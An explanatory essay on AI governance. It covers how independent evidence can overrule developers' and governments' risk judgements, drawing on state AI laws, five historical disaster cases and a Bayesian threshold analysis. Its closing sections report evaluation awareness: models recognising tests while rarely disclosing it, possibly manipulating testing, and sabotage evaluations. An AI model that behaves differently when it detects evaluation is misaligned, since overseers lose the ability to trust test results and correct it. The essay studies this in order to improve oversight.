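# How independent evidence can overrule a developer's or government's judgement of AI risk

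## What it takes to overrule a risk judgement

A risk judgement about an AI system is a technical conclusion about how likely the system is to do harm and how severe the harm would be. People use it to decide whether to build, release or restrict the system. Most such judgements come from governments and from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Both sometimes judge a dangerous system to be safe (a miss) or a safe system to be dangerous (a false alarm). A false alarm often does at least as much harm as a miss, because a useful tool is withheld and a regulator's few technical staff spend a year on the wrong model.

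Independent evidence means tests, data or analysis from people whom the developer or government making the judgement doesn't control and can't punish for the result. A contractor who hopes for next year's contract isn't independent, however honest the work, and neither is a government scientist whose minister can transfer awkward staff. A rival company's laboratory might be, although it has its own motives. Independent evidence can still be wrong, but there is one less reason to discount it.

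An override forces a developer or government to change a decision when it would otherwise have followed its own judgement. Much outside oversight falls short of this. An adviser may tell a company that its model is riskier than the company thinks, and the company may go ahead anyway. A law may make the company publish its reasoning, exposing the mistake without changing the decision. Persuasion can look the same as an override, as when a developer reads an outside test, changes its mind and delays the release. That is a good result, and easier to achieve than a court order, but it depends on the developer's willingness to be convinced. The delay counts as an override only if it would have happened even had the developer stayed unconvinced.

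### The four steps

A court, an inspectorate and an expert panel work very differently, but any mechanism that forces a correction has to get through the same four steps:

1. Someone obtains evidence that contradicts the judgement.
2. The evidence reaches a body with authority to act on it.
3. A rule fixes when that evidence prevails over the original judgement.
4. The body can compel a change.

Suppose a developer rates its new model "very low risk" for helping amateurs make a biological weapon because the model solved only one in ten laboratory problems in the company's own tests. A university group wants to run a similar test with better prompting, in which the model would solve six in ten.

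The process can stop at several points, however good the university's science is. The group may be unable to run the test because the developer's terms of use forbid it, or because outsiders get only a version of the model that refuses every question about pathogens. The judgement of "very low risk" then stands because nobody else has measured the risk. Or the group may get its result of six in ten but be unable to share it because it signed a confidentiality agreement, or post it somewhere that no official has the job of reading. If a regulator does read it, the developer may answer that no real amateur would prompt a model that way, while the group answers that some would. The regulator then has two expert opinions and no rule for choosing between them, so the existing decision to release the model will probably stand. Even if the regulator sides with the university, it may have no legal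 power to do more than write a letter, in which case the model stays on sale.

Correcting a false alarm takes the same four steps. If an agency blocks a harmless model because of a flawed test, the university's better test still has to reach someone with the power to act on it under some rule. In this case, that must be a body with authority over the agency, usually a court or a legislature.

### Who makes the judgements now

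Developers make their risk judgements mainly through two kinds of document. The older is the safety framework, a company's published rules for assessing severe risks and for what it will do at given danger levels. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published frameworks when the evaluation group METR counted them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

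The thresholds in a framework describe abilities. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another, on automating AI research, is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Each threshold comes with safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

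A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic added risk reports to its policy in February 2026. Each report must assess the overall risk from what the models can do, how that could lead to harm and what the safeguards achieve, and must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions and aims to submit them to independent outside reviewers.

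Anthropic calls its framework voluntary and has been free to rewrite it. Five versions took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The first dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The Anthropic staff member who led the rewrite conceded in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to pause alone under some conditions, and blamed the company for that impression. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. That seems right, but it also means that a framework binds a developer only as long as the developer agrees, unless someone else can enforce it.

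Specialised government bodies test models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them far more vulnerable than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking (planting instructions that make a model serve an attacker) and jailbreaking (prompting a model to bypass its safeguards). Regulators are newer to this work. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems independently and help the office review companies' frameworks. Other states have given the task to emergency and security agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks that large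 developers see in their own internal use of models. The equivalent body in Illinois is the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

### Why they get it wrong

A developer that finds its model dangerous has to pay for safeguards or lose time, while its rivals may do neither. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not binding itself alone, arguing that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may be sound, but a developer in this position still has a large financial interest in finding its model "below the threshold", and it makes that finding itself.

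Governments also have a stake in how risky AI is judged to be. According to Goodwin (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 out of concern that its testing, audit and shutdown requirements would hold back the state's leading AI companies. A federal executive order in December 2025 made it national policy to pursue "global AI dominance" through light regulation. Officials with such aims have a reason to welcome low estimates of risk. An American agency that compares a Chinese model with American ones can have a reason to welcome a high estimate for the Chinese model. Its finding on DeepSeek may well be correct, but an outsider should be able to check that kind of judgement for a false alarm.

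Missing data is another obstacle. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote with lead writer Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so officials often have to judge a model on what its developer chose to measure. Developers lack data too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, which leaves them unable to estimate the likelihood of any misuse they haven't listed.

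Shared assumptions are harder to spot because agreement looks like confirmation. The companies' frameworks resemble one another, and according to GovAI they became a foundation for the California and New York laws and the EU's AI Act. If the common template leaves out a danger, the developer's tests and the regulator's checklist will probably both leave it out, so the two will agree. The pool of specialists is also small. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one author moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues note that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, and that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and address systems built for narrow tasks.

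Some of the tests are weak. Reviewing its first year under a framework, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its public change log that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. Tests without these techniques underestimate what a determined user can get from the model, though Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. By February 2026, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its current policy adds that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is also a problem for outsiders,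 because an independent group that runs the same kind of test may get the same misleading result.

Anthropic accepts that a developer should not have the final say on risk. It says in its policy that the best arrangement is probably one in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement because it would bind competitors too, but the recommendation amounts to asking for the third and fourth steps.

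### The common template of the state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that follow nearly the same template and use the same thresholds (AGORA's archive copy of *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended; Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315). They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers, among other subjects,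 how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control. All three laws also require reports of serious incidents, California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, and only Illinois requires an external audit.

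California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and in early December 2026 it is the only one of the three state laws in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law does too, but its framework and audit duties begin only on January 1, 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models everywhere. The federal executive order of December 2025 does not itself cancel any state AI law, but it directs federal agencies to take steps that could lead to court challenges (Mondaq, *March 2026*, 2026).

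The template does more to supply evidence than to support the later steps. The developer still chooses its own danger thresholds. A state attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the ban on false statements exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the developer in the invented case honestly and reasonably believed its one-in-ten result, it broke no rule by publishing "very low risk". Repeating the claim after the university published six in ten would be harder to defend as reasonable, and that may be the closest the template comes to letting outside evidence affect the judgement itself.

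The training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations is also a risk judgement, made by legislatures, about which models deserve attention. Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, despite the weaknesses the federal testers had found, and that more efficient training could put other risky models below it too. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, but changing the threshold requires a vote of the legislature.

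## Five historical warnings and what became of them

The state AI laws are too new to show how often outside evidence changes decisions made under them. Spaceflight, nuclear power, aviation, car making and public water supply have longer records, and official inquiries have reconstructed who knew what, and when. In three cases (the space shuttle Challenger, the Fukushima nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX), somebody had described or calculated the danger before the disaster, but the decision did not change. Outsiders' measurements did overturn the official account of Volkswagen's diesel cars and of the drinking water in Flint, Michigan, although by then people in Flint had been drinking the water for about eighteen months.

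### Challenger, 1986

NASA, the US space agency, used a series of written reviews to clear Challenger for launch. Contractors first certified their own parts, then project managers at NASA's centres endorsed those certifications, and the head of space flight chaired the last review about two weeks before launch. Nobody mentioned trouble with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the two booster rockets, in any of the paperwork. On January 28, 1986, the seals in one of those joints failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing its crew of seven.

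NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight at roughly 1 in 100,000. Working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought great care might bring this a little below 1 in 100. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two orbiters in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate.

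Managers had also come to treat damage to the seals as evidence of safety. After one flight, a seal had eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. A test seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so managers claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

The evidence against this launch came from engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. On January 27 they learned that the temperature at the pad would be about 26°F (-3°C) the next morning. The coldest O-ring on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and the boosters from that flight had come back with jet-black grease between the seals, which meant hot gas had blown past the first seal. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to close a gap. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering,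 Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

The engineers' case had a weakness. A flight launched at 75°F had also leaked soot, and when someone on the call asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he could not. The discussion focused on the flights that had shown damage. Investigators later included the undamaged flights and found O-ring damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F or below, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The data for that comparison existed that night, but nobody had put them together.

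George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but added that he wouldn't launch over the company's objection. The launch could therefore go ahead on time only if Thiokol changed its mind. Its managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. During the break one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and they came back with a recommendation to launch. Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The company had been trying to show that its boosters weren't ready, whereas earlier reviews had always required it to show that they were.

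The two officials at the top of the launch chain, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, never heard about the dispute over the seals. Marshall's shuttle project manager decided not to take it to them. At about 11:30 that night, the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, spoke to Aldrich about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but he didn't mention the dispute. Aldrich and Moore also didn't know that Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint on the seals for six flights in a row. In his defence, Mulloy said that the launch broke no written temperature limit and that managers at his level settled many problems without passing them up. The Presidential Commission found it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

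The evidence existed, and NASA had the power to wait for a warmer day. But the warning got no further than one level below the people who could have delayed the launch, and the burden of proof had moved onto those who wanted to wait. The engineers weren't independent either. They worked for the company that sold NASA the boosters, and the company's managers could overrule them.

### Fukushima, 2002 to 2011

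Japan licensed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant between 1966 and 1972, assuming that no tsunami there would exceed 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and later to 6.1 metres. Its method counted only tsunamis with reliable historical traces, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011). The ground under reactors 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami more than 15 metres high hit the plant, which lost almost all its power. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 110,000 people had to leave their homes.

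In July 2002, nine years before the accident, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion publicly warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8, of a kind that raises large tsunamis, could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In the spring of 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that such an earthquake would produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. A separate calculation, based on a tsunami in the year 869, gave more than 9 metres.

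*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses testimony from later trials to trace how the company handled the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. TEPCO's tsunami specialists began planning a sea wall and a breakwater. At a meeting on July 31, 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to keep the existing design height and ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question first. One specialist testified to having "lost heart" at the meeting, and the head of the group saw the decision as buying time. Another senior manager, who had thought it unrealistic to build for such a wave, admitted to prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for rejecting the specialists' view.

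The postponement then blocked other work, because nobody could settle which water level to design for while the study was still running. When the specialists sought a joint effort across departments in 2009, a manager from another group asked how busy equipment makers could be expected to design for an unsettled level.

TEPCO has always called the 2008 result a trial calculation based on hypothetical assumptions. The standard method assumed no such earthquake off Fukushima, and there was no agreed model of the wave's source, so the calculation used one from an earthquake about 200 kilometres to the north. A spokesman repeated this defence in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. The uncertainty was real, but the company's specialists knew about it and still expected the Society's study to leave them with a large wave to defend against,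 because they had seen nothing that refuted the government's assessment.

By the end of 2010, Okuyama writes, TEPCO's engineers may also have known from the company's own estimates that the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres was only slightly below 1 in 10,000. Such a wave was almost certain to damage the core. The regulator's rough goal for containment failure was no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. TEPCO's published estimates of containment failure for these reactors, between 1.0 and 1.5 in 100 million, left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

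TEPCO could have bought watertight doors and a few portable power supplies while it waited for better science, without deciding whether the 15.7-metre estimate was right. Another operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, finished flood-proofing buildings at its Tokai Daini plant in September 2009 for 33 million yen (less than $400,000 at the time).

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), a regulator inside the ministry responsible for energy and industry, had the power to act. In September 2009, TEPCO told a NISA official orally that a tsunami of more than 6 metres could hit the plant. It handed over the 2008 results in writing only on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster. According to *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11*, a 2011 news report, a NISA office director then told the company to submit a report soon and take appropriate measures. TEPCO denied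 that NISA had instructed it to prepare for a larger tsunami. The Investigation Committee found that NISA had not asked for any specific preventive work on either occasion.

Meanwhile, TEPCO was trying to change the wording of the outside evidence. On March 3, 2011, its staff met officials from the education ministry, which ran the earthquake body's secretariat, and asked them to reword a draft warning about huge tsunamis on this coast. A revised draft five days later added that there were too few data to tell whether earthquakes like the one in 869 had happened repeatedly. TEPCO says it only wanted the text to be accurate. Okuyama considers this interference in a scientific judgement, because a company with a stake in the warning made its request in private.

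The 15.7-metre result took almost three years to reach the regulator on paper, so the failure began with getting evidence to someone who could act. But faster reporting alone might not have helped. The Investigation Committee found no sign that the regulators had tried to set their own method for evaluating tsunamis or criteria for judging defences against them, so an official who read the result in 2008 would have had no rule for deciding whether it should replace the 6.1-metre figure. Protection against accidents worse than the design assumed was also voluntary.

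### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX as safe in March 2017. The aircraft carried new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give crews instructions for handling such a failure. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

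The FAA had its own evidence against that decision. In early December 2018, its staff estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. Boeing's airline customers and foreign regulators didn't see this estimate. The public learned of it a year later, when the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives released it at a hearing.

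There was an argument for the FAA's choice, though it looks reckless given that number. The estimate of 15 crashes covered several decades and a fleet that would grow to thousands of aircraft. With fewer than 400 in service, it implied only a small chance of a crash during the few months that a software fix should take. The FAA also expected its instructions to crews to lower the risk in the meantime. On March 10, 2019, less than five months after the first crash, the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. Two such crashes in so small a fleet suggest that the estimate of 15 was far too low.

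Other countries then acted on much less information than the FAA had. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, and Indonesia followed the same day. On March 12 Singapore, Australia, Britain and several other European countries stopped flights, and the EU's aviation agency suspended the aircraft across its territory. That day the FAA's acting head maintained that its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding. Canada reversed its position and grounded the aircraft on March 13, citing satellite tracking data that showed similarities between the two flights. The United States did the same a few hours later, citing the refined satellite data and new evidence from the crash site. It did not let the aircraft carry passengers again until late 2020.

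For the first four and a half months, nobody outside the FAA and Boeing could properly challenge the judgement, because they didn't have the analysis. The FAA had produced the estimate itself and had the power to ground the fleet, but it treated the estimate as a reason to fix the software soon rather than to stop flying. After the second crash, foreign regulators didn't need to persuade the FAA, because each had legal control of its own airspace. Together they barred the aircraft from much of the world while the FAA still considered it safe. It is less clear that they forced the American decision, because new evidence arrived on the same day.

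### Volkswagen's diesel cars, 2013 to 2015

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board had certified that Volkswagen's diesel cars met strict limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. They based this on laboratory tests in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed driving cycle.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. The group expected diesels sold in America to do well and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had met the emissions standard in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which showed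 that a diesel could pass on the road and made it hard to blame the test method for the Volkswagens' results.

The university had no power over Volkswagen, but it had used the California regulator's laboratory for part of the work. When it published the results in May 2014, both regulators followed up on them. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled almost 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem. California's engineers tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, and told the company in July 2015 that emissions were still too high.

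The EPA and California then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. A carmaker needs a new certificate for each model year before it can sell the cars in the United States. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test and reduced emissions only while the test was running. The EPA described this sequence in its notice of violation later that month and put emissions at up to 40 times the standard. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

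All four steps worked here, though it took sixteen months from the publication of the results to Volkswagen's admission. The researchers didn't need the company's permission, since anyone can borrow or rent a car. Regulators had a legal limit to compare the measurements with, and they repeated the tests themselves, so Volkswagen could no longer dismiss the findings as one university's result. Delay also hurt Volkswagen, because it could not sell the new cars until it explained its emissions.

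### Flint's water, 2014 and 2015

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, then run by a state-appointed manager, began drawing its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. The state's environment department didn't require the city to add chemicals that keep pipes from corroding, and lead began to dissolve into the water. Lead harms children's brains even in small doses. Officials judged that the water met federal rules. In the first half of 2015 the city's own tests put the lead level at 11 parts per billion, below the federal action level of 15. (The figure is the 90th percentile, so nine in ten homes tested were at or below it.) But state officials had told the city to drop two high samples that would have raised the result above 15.

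In early 2015, LeeAnne Walters, a resident of Flint, Michigan, had her tap water tested, and one sample contained 397 parts per billion of lead. Miguel Del Toral, an EPA expert, warned in a memo that June that the city had no corrosion control. In July a spokesman for the state environment department told worried residents that they could "relax". Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, and his research team then sent sampling kits to residents. They got back 252 samples, with a 90th percentile of 25 parts per billion, and published the results as they came in. The state questioned the team's motives and stood by its own figures.

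The blood tests were harder to dismiss. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Flint's Hurley Medical Center, compared children's blood-lead results from before and after Flint's water source changed, and presented the findings on September 24, 2015. In the version she and three colleagues later published in the *American Journal of Public Health*, the share of children under five with elevated levels rose from 2.4% to 4.9%, and the rise was larger in the areas with the most lead in the water. State officials first said that their own data did not show this. Two months earlier, however, a state epidemiologist had found an unusual rise after the change, which managers had attributed to the season. When the state reanalysed its figures, it found the same pattern as the hospital. It accepted the result around October 1, and by October 16 Flint was back on water from Detroit.

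The state was persuaded to change course in October; no outside body ordered it to. It gave way when its own records matched the hospital's and the story was in the national news. Outsiders had supplied the evidence in good time, but the EPA, which could have compelled a change, did so only with an emergency order in January 2016, after the main decision had been made. The EPA's inspector general later concluded that the agency had had the authority and enough information to act in June 2015.

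### What hindsight and selection do to such cases

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people the same account of a little-known nineteenth-century war with different endings, or with none. People told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people given no ending did. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski ran a similar experiment in 1995 about a city deciding whether to guard against a flood. Three quarters of the people asked to judge in advance thought the flood was too unlikely to justify more precautions. Most of those told that the flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking them.

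Japanese investigators and judges have disagreed about Fukushima in much the same way. The parliament's commission, NAIIC, called the accident "profoundly manmade" and thought people should have foreseen it. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court held that the 2002 earthquake assessment was scientifically reliable and ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen (Nuclear Engineering International). The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025, finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami (*The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*). In March 2025 Japan's top court had finalized the acquittal of two former executives on criminal negligence charges (Arab News, 2025).

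Courts also disagree about whether an override would have saved the plant. A district court in Maebashi held in 2017 that raising the air vents, or moving backup power to higher ground, would have prevented the accident. Later rulings have mostly gone the other way on the government's responsibility. JURIST (2023) described an appeal in which the court reasoned that stricter regulation would not have been enough, because the real tsunami differed from the predicted one in size and direction. 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the Osaka District Court reached a similar conclusion on September 2, 2026, rejecting evacuees' claims against the state but ordering TEPCO to pay some of them. A sea wall built in 2008 against the calculated wave might have failed, but the case for cheap flood-proofing is stronger because it would have helped against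 waves from any direction.

The warning from Boisjoly and the other Challenger engineers would also have looked like a false alarm if the shuttle had returned safely. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the data available before the flight to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 31°F was at least 13%. That is a terrible risk to take with seven lives, but even at twice that figure the shuttle would probably have returned safely.

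The way these cases were selected also distorts the picture. A list of ignored warnings starts from a known failure and works back to whoever predicted it, so every warning on it is correct. Inquiries don't examine ignored warnings that came to nothing, or most of the warnings that officials heeded in time. Mulloy said that his level settled many problems without passing them up, so there may be many such cases. Because all five cases were misses, a regulator can't use them to estimate how likely the next warning is to be true, and would need other evidence on how often alarms prove false. The two corrections may also be unusual, since nobody has counted the university studies that found a real problem that no regulator followed up.

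### Was the evidence missing, or did it lack force?

Despite those limits, the cases can show where a correct warning was held up. Evidence was available in all five. The engineers' presentation on the Challenger launch was the weakest, but even there the data for a much stronger case were on file. The losing side usually lacked a way to make someone act on what it knew.

The Challenger, Fukushima and 737 MAX evidence came mostly from people who worked for the organisation making the judgement or for its contractor. In the Volkswagen and Flint cases, university researchers and a hospital doctor could publish without asking the people they contradicted. That difference probably mattered, but the cases also differed in whether the evidence could be checked. Volkswagen's emissions and Flint's lead contamination were already happening, so anyone with the right equipment could measure them again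 and get a similar answer. The other three warnings were forecasts of rare events, which no test could settle beforehand. AI risk judgements include both kinds. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, but it has no such way to check an estimate of the chance that the model will escape human control.

Whether the activity could continue during the dispute also seems to have mattered a good deal. NASA had a launch scheduled, TEPCO's reactors kept running while the engineers' society studied the wave, and the 737 MAX kept flying while Boeing rewrote its software. In all three cases, the default was to carry on while there was doubt. Volkswagen was the only one of the five that had to stop selling something until it had answered the evidence.

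| Case | Official judgement | Contrary evidence | Who held it | Who could act | Where it failed or worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Ready to launch | No flight experience below 53°F; seal damage on the coldest flight | Engineers at the booster maker | NASA's top launch officials | Never reached them; burden of proof reversed |
| Fukushima | Tsunami of 6.1 m at most | Calculated wave of up to 15.7 m | TEPCO's tsunami specialists | TEPCO's managers; the regulator, NISA | Reached NISA in writing four days before the disaster; no rule for using it |
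| 737 MAX | Safe to fly during the software fix | About 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life | The FAA | The FAA; each foreign regulator in its own airspace | FAA kept the estimate internal and let the aircraft fly; foreign regulators acted after the second crash |
| Volkswagen | Diesels meet the limits | Road emissions of 5 to 35 times the limit | West Virginia University, then California's regulator | EPA and California | Regulators repeated the tests and withheld approval of new models |
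| Flint | Water meets federal rules | Lead at 25 parts per billion; more children with high blood lead | Virginia Tech; Hurley Medical Center | The state; the EPA | State gave way once its own data agreed; EPA's order came three months later |

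## How strong outside evidence must be before it prevails

Japan's nuclear regulator had no rule for weighing TEPCO's tsunami calculation against the tsunami height the plant was designed to withstand. Decision theory offers a rule for any such dispute. For an AI system, it requires numerical values for the probability that the system is dangerous, the loss from stopping it if it is harmless, and the loss from releasing it if it is dangerous.

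Call the cost of a false alarm C. It includes the developer's lost sales and whatever users would have gained. Call the cost of a miss L, meaning the harm that stopping the system would have prevented, less what stopping it would have cost. If the probability of danger is p, a regulator who stops the system loses C with probability 1 − p, and one who releases it loses L with probability p. Stopping has the lower expected cost when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

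p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a miss would do 30 times as much harm as a false alarm, so L = 30C. The threshold is then 1/31, or about 3.2%. A regulator should therefore stop a system that it thinks is 95% likely to be harmless, because the remaining 5% chance of harm is above the threshold.

### What one test result is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives how much a test result should change p. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of danger after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often dangerous systems produce that result than harmless ones.

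Suppose experts think a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. The available test flags 60% of dangerous systems (its sensitivity) and 5% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). These figures, like the costs, are invented. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12, which raises the odds to 12 to 19, a probability of about 39%. A clean result has a ratio of 40/95, because the test passes 40% of dangerous systems and 95% of harmless ones. That lowers the probability to about 2.2%.

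Counting models gives the same answer. Of 2,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are harmless. The test flags 60 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the harmless ones, so 60 of the 155 flagged models, or 39%, are dangerous. Most of the alarms are false, but stopping a flagged model is still right because 39% is far above 3.2%. Outside evidence should therefore sometimes prevail even when the outsiders are probably wrong.

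| Evidence | Probability of danger | Release at a 3.2% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | No |
| One positive | 39% | No |
| Two independent positives | 88% | No |
| One positive and one clean, independent | 21% | No |
| One clean | 2.2% | Yes |
| Two independent clean results | 0.9% | Yes |

When a developer and an outside group disagree, their results are usually mixed, with one positive and one clean. If their tests are equally good and independent, the positive result is much stronger evidence than the clean one, because this test rarely flags a harmless model but often passes a dangerous one. It would take four independent clean results to outweigh one positive and bring the model back below the threshold.

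To reach the threshold, a critic's evidence needs a likelihood ratio of at least C/L divided by the starting odds. If everyone agreed that the model had only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the ratio would have to be about 33. Reaching that would take two independent positive results, since each has a ratio of only 12.

### When the model recognises the test

A clean result is reassuring only if the test would probably have caught a dangerous model. If dangerous models behave better when they recognise a test, its sensitivity falls. At a sensitivity of 10%, the test passes 90% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones, so a clean result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 5% to about 4.7%. That is still above the threshold for clearing the model. With the other numbers unchanged, sensitivity must be at least about 40% for a clean result to clear it.

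Nobody has measured how far evaluation awareness reduces the sensitivity of real tests, but models often recognise that they are being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, testing by the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who relies on the model to mention the test will therefore miss most cases of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. The evaluator was right to decline, because the test's sensitivity was unknown. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four models, but how reassuring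 that is depends on how often the tests would have caught a model that was willing to do it.

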